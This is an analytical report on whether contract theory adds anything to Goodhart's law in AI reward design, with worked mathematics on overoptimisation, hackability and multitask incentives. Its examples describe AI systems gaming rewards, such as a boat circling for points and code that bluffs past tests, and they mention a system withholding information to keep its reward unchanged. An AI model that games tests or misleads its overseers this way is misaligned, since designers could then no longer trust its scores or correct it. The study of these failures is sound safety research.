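# Whether contract theory adds anything beyond Goodhart's law to AI reward design

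## What do Goodhart's law and contract theory each say about a badly chosen reward?

Reward design means choosing what a machine learning system gets credit for during training. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule gives a program's behaviour a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Designers can seldom compute what they actually want, the true objective, so they reward a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with it. Sometimes the program scores well on the proxy without achieving the objective. AI researchers mostly describe this with Goodhart's law, the claim that a proxy stops tracking its target once someone optimises it. A smaller group uses contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party gets another to do a job that the first can neither fully specify nor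 fully watch. It is not obvious that contract theory gives a designer any information that Goodhart's law does not.

Goodhart's law and contract theory both fit an example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would be an adequate measure of racing. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

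In Goodhart's terms, the score was a proxy for racing. Among people who try to win, score and progress presumably rise together, because the targets lie along the route. Training selected for score alone, and the two stopped rising together. In the terms of contract theory, OpenAI was the principal, which delegates a task, and the program was the agent, which carries it out. The reward was their contract. It specified points for each target but had no term about finishing, and the agent did the best it could under those terms. DeepMind (2020) described the same episode in engineering terms: the points were a shaping reward, given along the way to make learning easier, and they made going in circles the best strategy. All three accounts fit, but all were given after the fact, so the boat example alone cannot show that one is better than another.

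### The training terms

A policy is the trained model, seen as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The boat's policy in CoastRunners turned the state of the game into steering, and a language model's policy turns a prompt into probabilities over possible replies. CoastRunners had a built-in score, but there is no ready-made score for how helpful an answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers therefore ask people to compare replies and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. The policy is then trained against the reward model's scores, which are a proxy for the raters' preferences, which are themselves a proxy for quality.

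Developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The policy then maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ the reference and β the size of the charge. The KL term (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the replies that π produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier π makes each reply than π₀ does. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point. A small one lets it go wherever the reward is highest.

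The problem persists outside video games. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some proxies in current use: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. Reward hacking means scoring highly on such a measure through behaviour the designer did not intend, and Rogero finds that more capable models do it in more sophisticated ways.

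### A law that began in economics

Goodhart's law itself comes from economics, so the comparison with contract theory is less tidy than it sounds. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets. Each chose the measure of the money supply that had been most steadily related to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure for control purposes. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a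 good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

The same account ties the law to the Lucas critique, the macroeconomic argument that people change their behaviour when the authorities change the rules, because their incentives change. Incentives were therefore part of the law early on. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models the law with people who alter their data, at a known cost, to suit an algorithm that will score them. If that cost rises with the square of the alteration, the resulting bias is proportional to the strength of the ridge penalty, a standard device for keeping a regression's coefficients small. This prediction is quantitative, but it concerns people gaming a finished algorithm, not a policy in training.

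In AI the law usually appears without the incentives, as a statement about proxies and optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms behind it:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest. A basketball team that drafts on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), makes this mistake.
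- Extremal: strong selection reaches conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register.
- Causal: the person in charge acts on the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal, like a teacher who improves the class's results by changing the grades.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different goals, acts on the proxy.

The adversarial mechanism covers what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In their model, the regulator offers an incentive that adds its metric to the agent's existing goal. This is already a rudimentary contract, because the agent has its own interests and its payment is tied to a measure. But the model does not specify how strong the payment should be or what happens to the agent's other work as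 the payment grows.

It is also unclear which mechanism explains the boat. If the policy is only what OpenAI's training procedure selected, the case looks extremal, because selection for score went past the region where score and racing agree. If the policy is a party that wants points, it is a cobra effect. The answer depends on whether trained models pursue reward at all, which researchers dispute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training that pushes too hard on a reward model, set the adversarial mechanism aside because its models were not powerful enough for such strategies, and warned that the trends it measured might break down once models were. Rogero's finding four years later that models increasingly cheat on tests makes it harder to exclude the mechanism on those grounds, whether or not the models want reward.

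### Contracts, complete and incomplete

Contract theory starts with the agent's choice. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example. The agent can make no effort, a moderate effort or a large effort, at a cost to himself of 0, 1 or 2 respectively. No effort produces an outcome worth 0 to the principal. Moderate effort produces an outcome worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. Large effort produces the outcome worth 7 five times in six, and the outcome worth 1 otherwise. The principal sees the outcome but not the effort, which economists call hidden action.

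If she pays 1 for the middling outcome and 3 for the good one, moderate effort nets the agent 2 − 1 = 1 on average, and large effort nets him 8/3 − 2 = 2/3. He therefore makes the moderate effort, and she keeps 4 − 2 = 2. The best contract pays 3 for the good outcome and nothing for the middling one. Either effort then nets him 1/2. By convention he breaks the tie in her favour and makes the large effort, so she keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

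The example also illustrates what economists call comparative statics, which are statements of how the outcome changes when one condition of a model changes. Call the payment for the middling outcome t and hold the other payment at 3. Moderate effort then nets the agent 1/2 + t/2, and large effort nets him 1/2 + t/6 (a calculation added here to the survey's figures). Any positive t therefore makes him prefer moderate effort, so paying for a result that the principal values makes him work less hard. This does not follow from the maxim that measures go bad when they become targets. But it depends on effort having a cost to the agent, and it is far from clear whether a policy in training bears any such cost.

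In that example the contract at least covers every outcome that can occur. A complete contingent contract goes further and sets an enforceable reward for each of the agent's actions in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party meant this seemingly complete promise to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. An incomplete contract leaves some actions or circumstances unspecified or unenforceable. Economists treat such contracts as the normal case and ask which incomplete contract is best.

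### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, argued that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" rather than accidents of poor engineering. They proposed that AI researchers design the best reward they can, given that it will be wrong somewhere. They based their case on a table that pairs six reasons why contracts are incomplete with six reasons why rewards are misspecified.

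Contracts and rewards are incomplete for three similar reasons. The first is bounded rationality. People who write contracts or rewards cannot think of every contingency, so the policy causes side effects that nobody considered. The lagoon in CoastRunners is an example. The second is effort. Drafting another clause takes work, as does engineering another reward term, and at some point both kinds of designer stop. The third is that some things cannot go into a contract because no court could verify them, just as some things cannot go into a reward because designers do not yet know how to train on them. Designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving fast without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is much harder.

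People also leave some gaps on purpose, for two reasons. Parties to a contract sometimes plan to renegotiate once they know more, much as developers plan to revise a reward after seeing what it produces. The parties may also expect a third party, such as a judge, to fill the gap if a dispute arises. The table lists third-party completion for AI as well, though it is less obvious who the third party would be.

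The parallel is weaker for the last pair, strategic behaviour. A human party to a contract may keep quiet about a contingency because raising it would give away valuable information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that people do not bargain with machines over the machines' rewards. They instead point to a training technique in which designers hide information from a learning system so that it generalises better, and to the possibility that a future system might withhold information so that its designers leave its current reward alone.

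"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" raises a larger difficulty. A human agent has his own interests, which the contract exists to deal with, whereas an AI system's goal comes from its designer. Its answer is that a conflict of interest appears as soon as the reward differs from what people value, since the system then pursues the reward at the expense of what they value. The paper's term for ordinary systems of this kind is "weakly strategic". This answer assumes that the system acts to increase its reward, which is again the disputed point.

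Most of the table explains why rewards have gaps, but it doesn't show what a policy will do with a given gap. An experienced engineer could have written the first two rows without reading any economics.

### Renaming, or something more

One answer, then, is that contract theory restates Goodhart's law in economic terms. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) summarises principal-agent models as highlighting how optimising measurable proxies can lead agents away from the principal's true objectives. That is Goodhart's law with a principal and an agent added. The slides for Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's May 2018 talk, *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting*, provide some unintended support for this answer because they list the same consequences for an incomplete contract and a misspecified reward, namely strategic behaviour, exploitation of gaps and sub-optimal behaviour. *Reward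 Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which also builds on contract theory, calls their 2018 proposal "mostly a conceptual framework".

The other answer is that contract theory predicts whether an unmeasured quality rises or falls when the reward for a measured one goes up, and by how much, and supplies rules for what the designer should do about it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, grant that the core insight is already known in economics, but claim that their version carries over the comparative statics and lets a designer compute the direction and relative severity of reward hacking before deployment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers sometimes give a smaller reward for what is easy to measure, consider who holds the right to decide when the reward gives no guidance, and build systems that can read the implied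 terms that surround any human agreement.

A strict standard for deciding between these answers is whether contract theory yields a prediction or recommendation that Goodhart's law does not imply. New vocabulary does not meet this standard, even if it prompts good questions. The test also depends on how broadly the law is read. Contract theory can add nothing if "adversarial Goodhart" is defined to cover everything anyone could say about incentives, but the test is too easy to pass if the law is only Strathern's sentence. A reasonable baseline is the law together with the four mechanisms and whatever mathematics people can give them without a model of an agent who weighs payments against costs. A result that goes beyond this baseline must still hold for a policy in training, not just for an employee.

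For the boat, Goodhart's law gives a designer reason to distrust very high scores. A contract model would add something if she could use it to work out whether a bonus for finishing would be enough, or whether the points for targets have to come down first, and by how much. It will be harder to judge whether contract theory adds anything when the two give similar advice. Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 multitask model describes an agent who divides effort among tasks that are not equally measurable. Its best-known recommendation is to weaken the incentive on the measured task. People who don't read economics research already draw a similar lesson from Goodhart's law, which is to optimise the proxy less hard.

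## How precise can Goodhart's law be made without any economics?

Advice to optimise the proxy less hard is useful only if the designer can tell when to stop. A sceptic about contract theory can point to existing mathematics on this question, most of it published since 2022. This work requires only a true objective, a proxy and some process that pushes the proxy up, with no principal, contract or agent who dislikes effort.

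### Proxies that can never mislead

Ideally, a designer would have a proxy that is safe to optimise however far training goes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise. A pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders, so that moving from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A tie under one of the rewards does not count as a disagreement.

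Suppose a coding model can solve a task, admit that it can't, or bluff with code that doesn't work. The designer values these at 2, 1 and 0. The proxy is a set of tests, which give 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always solve | 2 | 1 |
| Always admit failure | 1 | 0 |
| Always bluff | 0 | 0 |
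| Solve a quarter of tasks, bluff on the rest | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two rewards never rank any two of the first three policies in opposite orders, since the tests score admitting failure and bluffing the same. But a language model's policy is a set of probabilities, so it can also be a mixture like the one in the last row. Adding this fourth policy makes the pair of rewards hackable, because the mixture scores higher than always admitting failure on the tests but lower on the designer's reward.

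Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the normal case. In any finite environment, once the set includes all probabilistic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If we plot each policy as a point with these frequencies as coordinates, each reward increases steadily in one direction. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other. This remains true if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. But a finite list of policies, like the first three rows, always has a non-trivial unhackable proxy.

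The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because the definition counts every disagreement, including policies with a terrible proxy score and an excellent true one, which training on the proxy would be unlikely to find. In the paper's example, an agent learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change along the way. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked. The theorem shows a designer that almost any proxy could mislead, but not when it will or how much she will lose.

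*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a looser definition. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's level. Suppose the coding model initially solves a fifth of its tasks and admits failure on the rest. Because it never bluffs, its test score correlates perfectly with the true reward, which averages 1.2. If training turns it into the policy in the last row, the test score rises from 0.2 to 0.25 while the true reward falls to 0.5. Safety in this looser sense is easier to achieve, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that proxies corrected by its method are safe in this sense.

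### How far to push a reward model

The best-known measurements of how much a designer loses come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI tracked true quality while they optimised against a reward model. Using people would have taken a very large number of judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They had this model label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimised against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

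They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward, R, followed two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β governs how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL penalty. Both α and β may depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of its training data.

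The paper shows its fitted values only in graphs, so this example uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 for illustration. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/2β = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or picking the best of about 147 answers. The gain at that point is α²/4β = 1, in standard deviations of the gold score. (One of the paper's captions gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) The whole gain would be gone by d = 4, which would require picking the best of about 24 million answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βd.

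Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They also found that proxies with more parameters or more data held up better under optimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty made training stop sooner but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. They calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh feedback each time, would add βd log k to the final gold reward if α and β stayed constant.

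The regressional mechanism, noise in the proxy, cannot explain why the gold reward eventually falls. If the gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. This is half a point when the variances are equal, and it is never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal mechanism, in which training reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep scoring longer answers higher after length has stopped helping.

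Later work has supported the general shape more than the exact formulas. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted their results too, with GPT-4 judging quality. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results may not be much evidence for the logarithm.

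Work in 2022 left the role of data unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model choosing an answer as picking from a set of independent, normally distributed rewards using only M pairwise comparisons. If K is the KL divergence that the designer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The smaller of the two terms limits the gain, so K should grow with log M. More data therefore helps very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40 percent.

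The same paper tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square-root-logarithm formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels were clean, and about 95 to 96 percent when they were noisy. A plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels. The experiments did not use human judges or train a policy. The formula is an upper bound on the gain, which does not by itself imply that the true reward will fall, so Gao and colleagues' curves remain the more direct guide to the loss from optimizing a proxy too far.

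### Rare, large errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a proxy's rare, extreme errors can matter more than its typical ones. They write the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns, and light-tailed otherwise, as with the normal distribution.

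When the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies provably achieve arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward overstates the quality of one answer in a billion by 1,000 points or more. A policy that gives such answers 1 percent of the time, and is otherwise unchanged, gains about 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the starting policy. If the tail falls off as an inverse cube, errors of a million or more occur once in 10¹⁸ answers. Giving those answers once in 100,000 times gains the same 10 points at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. True quality barely changes in either case because nearly all the answers stay the same. If the errors were instead normal with standard deviation 1, giving answers with errors of 1,000 or more 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence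 of about 5,000, so a KL penalty would prevent it.

Errors do much less harm when they are light-tailed and independent of quality, because relaxing the KL penalty then keeps raising average quality. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward. The reward is the sum of quality and error, so this factor splits into one part for quality and one for error. Because the error is independent of quality, its part doesn't change average quality.

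Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, but their scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. A search for text strings with extreme scores found little worth exploiting, because using the best string 1 percent of the time would increase KL divergence by about 13 and reward by only roughly 0.02.

With independent, light-tailed errors, the gold reward should not have fallen in the 2022 experiments, but it did. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. In their example, a reward model scores very good and very bad answers accurately but makes large errors on those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors, and quality stops improving. The paper gives the limit for quality as 0, the average. Reworking the example gives 1, the top of the middling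 band, but their point still holds. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the problem to the tails. They examine how well a measure correlates with the goal among the candidates that score highest on it. They call it weak Goodhart when this correlation vanishes, which makes further selection useless, and strong Goodhart when it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful. Strong Goodhart appears when the measure's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

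For thick-tailed errors, they suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all candidates. That is nearly half the candidates when ρ = 0.9 and 14 percent when ρ = 0.99. When goal and error are both normal, the measure stays correlated with the goal among the selected candidates until the fraction falls to roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² = 1/ρ² − 1. For ρ = 0.99, this is about one candidate in 50 billion. So a designer who knows only that her proxy correlates well with quality knows very little about how hard she can optimise for it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the same distinction between weak and strong Goodhart to argue for a limit on optimising general-purpose AI.

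Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and report that when both are light-tailed, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. This finding fits poorly with Kwa and colleagues' explanation of the 2022 results. But the finding cannot hold for every kind of dependence, because if the error grows fast enough as quality falls, the proxy favours bad answers.

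Unlike the fitted curves, the work on tails suggests changing the reward itself. A bounded reward has no heavy tail, so it rules out the catastrophic case. But Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, because a trading agent with capped rewards, for example, has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the caps.

### A geometric rule for stopping

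The geometry behind the hackability theorem can also explain why true reward often rises before it falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) again treats each policy as a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each state. In a finite environment, these points fill a solid with flat faces. The true reward and the proxy each correspond to a direction, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. Eventually training hits a face and has to slide along it, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

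If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ, she can work out when to stop training. If φ is the angle between the proxy and the current direction of training, the true reward could lie as far as φ + θ from that direction, and it may be falling once the sum passes 90 degrees. She should therefore stop when cos φ drops below sin θ. In practice, she tracks the proxy reward gained per unit of distance at each step and stops when that rate falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, she stops at half the highest rate.

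Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial environments with random rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, so even here Goodhart's law was only a tendency. Stopping early prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle θ, though only one is real. If the designer underestimates θ, the guarantee no longer holds. The paper suggests estimating the angle from expert judgements, but it is hard to see how anyone would reliably bound the angle between a reward model and "be helpful".

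*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that designers should limit the agent's capability. It measures, in bits, how much information a proxy carries about the true reward. Unless that number is astronomically large, a sufficiently capable agent does worse by maximising the proxy than by ignoring it. The paper's "Goldilocks' Law" adds that, for any positive number of bits, some proxy carrying that much information improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

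### What the mathematics leaves out

The sceptic has a strong case on when to stop optimising. A designer who can estimate α and β, or θ, or the tail of the error, gets a definite answer, and in some cases an estimate of the loss. If contract theory can only recommend weaker optimisation, it adds nothing to this.

But all of these results treat the true objective as a single number. A designer might know that her coding model's true reward will peak at a KL divergence of 4 without knowing what goes wrong after that. The model might bluff more, write less secure code, or write code that nobody else can read, and each would need a different remedy. The results also mostly take the proxy as given, so she can't use them to decide whether to include test results in the reward, or how much weight to give them relative to a rating for candour.

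One small example in Skalse and colleagues does address what a reward can omit. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom alone is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because a clean attic earns more reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. But the example has no trade-off between rooms, since cleaning the attic never takes time away from the kitchen. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's theorem on rewards that ignore some attributes comes closer to modelling that trade-off, but it relies on economists' assumptions of diminishing marginal utility and rising opportunity cost.

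A mathematician can split the true objective into several attributes without using economics, but something then has to determine how much of one attribute the policy gives up when training rewards another. In Karwowski and colleagues' geometry, the shape of the solid determines this trade-off, and a designer would have to work out that shape afresh for every environment. Contract theory derives the trade-off from an assumption about the agent's disutility of effort, which takes much less work if the assumption is reasonable for a trained model.

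These theories cover proxies in general. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's candidates, for example, could be research papers, strategic plans or the weights of a neural network. This breadth does not make contract theory redundant, just as the general laws of motion do not replace a theory of bridges, but it does mean that contract theory has to be compared with these theories result by result.

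## What does the multitask model predict that Goodhart's law does not?

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced their model with a dispute over paying teachers bonuses based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected the bonuses to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and clear speech and writing. Goodhart's law is consistent with the opponents' concern, since it predicts that scores will become a worse guide to education once pay depends on them. But students could still learn more overall, so the law does not settle whether a school should pay the bonuses.

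### Two tasks and one measure

Let t₁ be the teacher's effort on basic skills, which the tests measure, and t₂ his effort on higher-order thinking, which they don't. Zero stands for what he would do on a salary alone. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus, so t₂ can be negative. The teacher then puts less effort into thinking skills than he would have if nobody had offered him a bonus. Moving away from this baseline costs him

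½c₁₁t₁² + c₁₂t₁t₂ + ½c₂₂t₂².

The constants c₁₁ and c₂₂ set how quickly each task gets harder as effort on it increases, and c₁₂ links the two tasks. If c₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, so more effort on one makes the other harder, as when both take time from the same lesson. If it is negative, they are complements, as when teaching students to read fluently makes it easier to teach them to argue.

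The teacher earns a salary plus b times the test score, where b is the incentive strength. The score is t₁ plus random noise with variance s². His risk aversion is r, so the bonus is worth ½rs²b² less to him than its average. The school, as principal, values the two efforts at w₁ and w₂ per unit.

The teacher raises each effort until a little more would cost him as much as it earns:

c₁₁t₁ + c₁₂t₂ = b

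c₁₂t₁ + c₂₂t₂ = 0

The second equation gives t₂ = −(c₁₂/c₂₂)t₁. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills therefore reduces effort on thinking skills by c₁₂/c₂₂ units, or increases it if c₁₂ is negative. Substituting this into the first equation gives t₁ = b/D, where D = c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂.

The salary has to make the job worth taking, so the school ends up paying for the teacher's effort and his risk. It does best by maximising the value of his work minus both costs:

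(w₁ − w₂c₁₂/c₂₂)b/D − b²/(2D) − ½rs²b²

The maximum is at

b = (w₁ − w₂c₁₂/c₂₂) / (1 + rs²(c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂)).

Holmström and Milgrom derive this condition for more general values and costs, and give no numbers. The numbers in the table are this report's own calculation, with w₁, c₁₁, c₂₂ and rs² all equal to 1.

| c₁₂ | w₂ | Best b | Basic skills, t₁ | Thinking skills, t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
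| 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.29 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

The sign of b depends only on the numerator, so noise and risk aversion weaken the reward but cannot reverse it. Rewarding test scores helps only if w₁/w₂ exceeds c₁₂/c₂₂, so that the gain in basic skills outweighs the loss in thinking skills. When c₁₂ is 0.5 and w₂ is 2, the gain and the loss cancel, and the school should not reward test scores at all, even though it values basic skills and can measure them. If it overlooked thinking skills and set b at 0.50, it would be 0.29 worse off than with a plain salary.

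When w₂ is 3, the best b is a penalty for good scores. But a teacher can usually lower his students' scores easily, and Holmström and Milgrom point out that zero is then the best the principal can do. A zero reward is therefore right for a range of values of w₂, not just one.

A designer who had learned only to optimise proxies less hard would get the complements case wrong. When the tasks are complements, the best b is 0.86, well above the 0.50 for unrelated tasks, because rewarding the measured task also improves the unmeasured one. The tasks must be complements in the agent's costs. If the school values basic and thinking skills more in combination, that changes w₁ and w₂ but adds no separate cross-term to the formula.

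This simple version does worse than the mathematics of Goodhart's law in one respect. With w₁ and w₂ fixed, the value of the teacher's work, before costs, changes linearly as b rises, so it either climbs indefinitely or falls from the start. Gao and colleagues instead found a rise followed by a fall in their experiments with reward models. The multitask model can produce a peak only if the unmeasured task becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, which Holmström and Milgrom's general version allows. If c₁₂/c₂₂ is 0.5, the peak comes when another unit of thinking skills is worth twice as much as another unit of basic skills.

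### A bad measure of one task weakens the reward for another

Suppose the school can now measure thinking skills too, but only noisily, while it measures basic skills perfectly. Let both tasks be worth 1, with c₁₂ = 0.5, and let N be the teacher's risk aversion times the variance of the new measure. Holmström and Milgrom's general formula then gives a reward of 1/(1 + N) for thinking skills and 1 − ½N/(1 + N) for basic skills (again a calculation added here). With no noise, both rewards are 1. At N = 1 they are 0.50 and 0.75, and as N grows they approach 0 and 0.50. The reward for basic skills falls even though basic skills are still measured perfectly.

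Holmström (2016) explains why in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. At a reward of 1, the last bit of effort on basic skills is worth exactly as much as the burden it puts on the agent, so giving up a little of it loses almost nothing. The same small cut makes effort on thinking skills less burdensome, which brings a real gain. The principal can therefore encourage a task she measures badly either by paying for it directly, however poor the measure, or by paying less for whatever competes with it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars, arguing that a designer may need to reward speed less than she could if her unreliable rewards for cooperative driving are to have much effect. They add that she should sometimes not reward an easily measured outcome at all.

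The most extreme case in the 1991 paper is home remodelling. Contracts for this work seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmström and Milgrom suppose that the contractor can shift his time freely between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. They also suppose that the job is worthless to her without those qualities. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads him to spend all his time on speed. On a fixed fee, he willingly works up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he follows her instructions. A fixed fee is therefore best even if he is indifferent to risk.

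This conclusion relies heavily on the contractor being indifferent between fast and careful work. If he even slightly preferred fast work, a fixed fee would no longer ensure careful work. The quadratic example is less fragile, since small changes in the costs change b only a little.

### Distortion is not noise

A performance measure can be bad because it is noisy or because it rewards the wrong things. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) uses a multitask model to describe any such measure by its risk and its distortion. Distortion is easiest to see when the agent is indifferent to risk and his tasks do not interact.

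Let v list how much each kind of effort adds to value, and m how much each adds to the measure. If effort e costs ½e² on each task, the agent supplies effort b·mᵢ on task i. The principal's gain is b(v·m) − ½b²|m|², which is largest at b = (v·m)/|m|². Dividing this best gain by the first-best, the outcome she would choose if she could measure and enforce everything, gives

(v·m)² / (|v|²|m|²) = cos²θ,

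where θ is the angle between v and m. A measure that points in the same direction as value captures everything, and one at right angles to it captures nothing.

If a measure omits a task, with v = (1, 1) and m = (1, 0), the angle between v and m is 45 degrees, so the best contract captures 50 percent of the first-best. But the best b is still 1, the same as if only the measured task existed. Since the tasks do not interact, a weaker reward would lose some of the measured work and gain nothing. The principal can recover the other half only by finding another measure.

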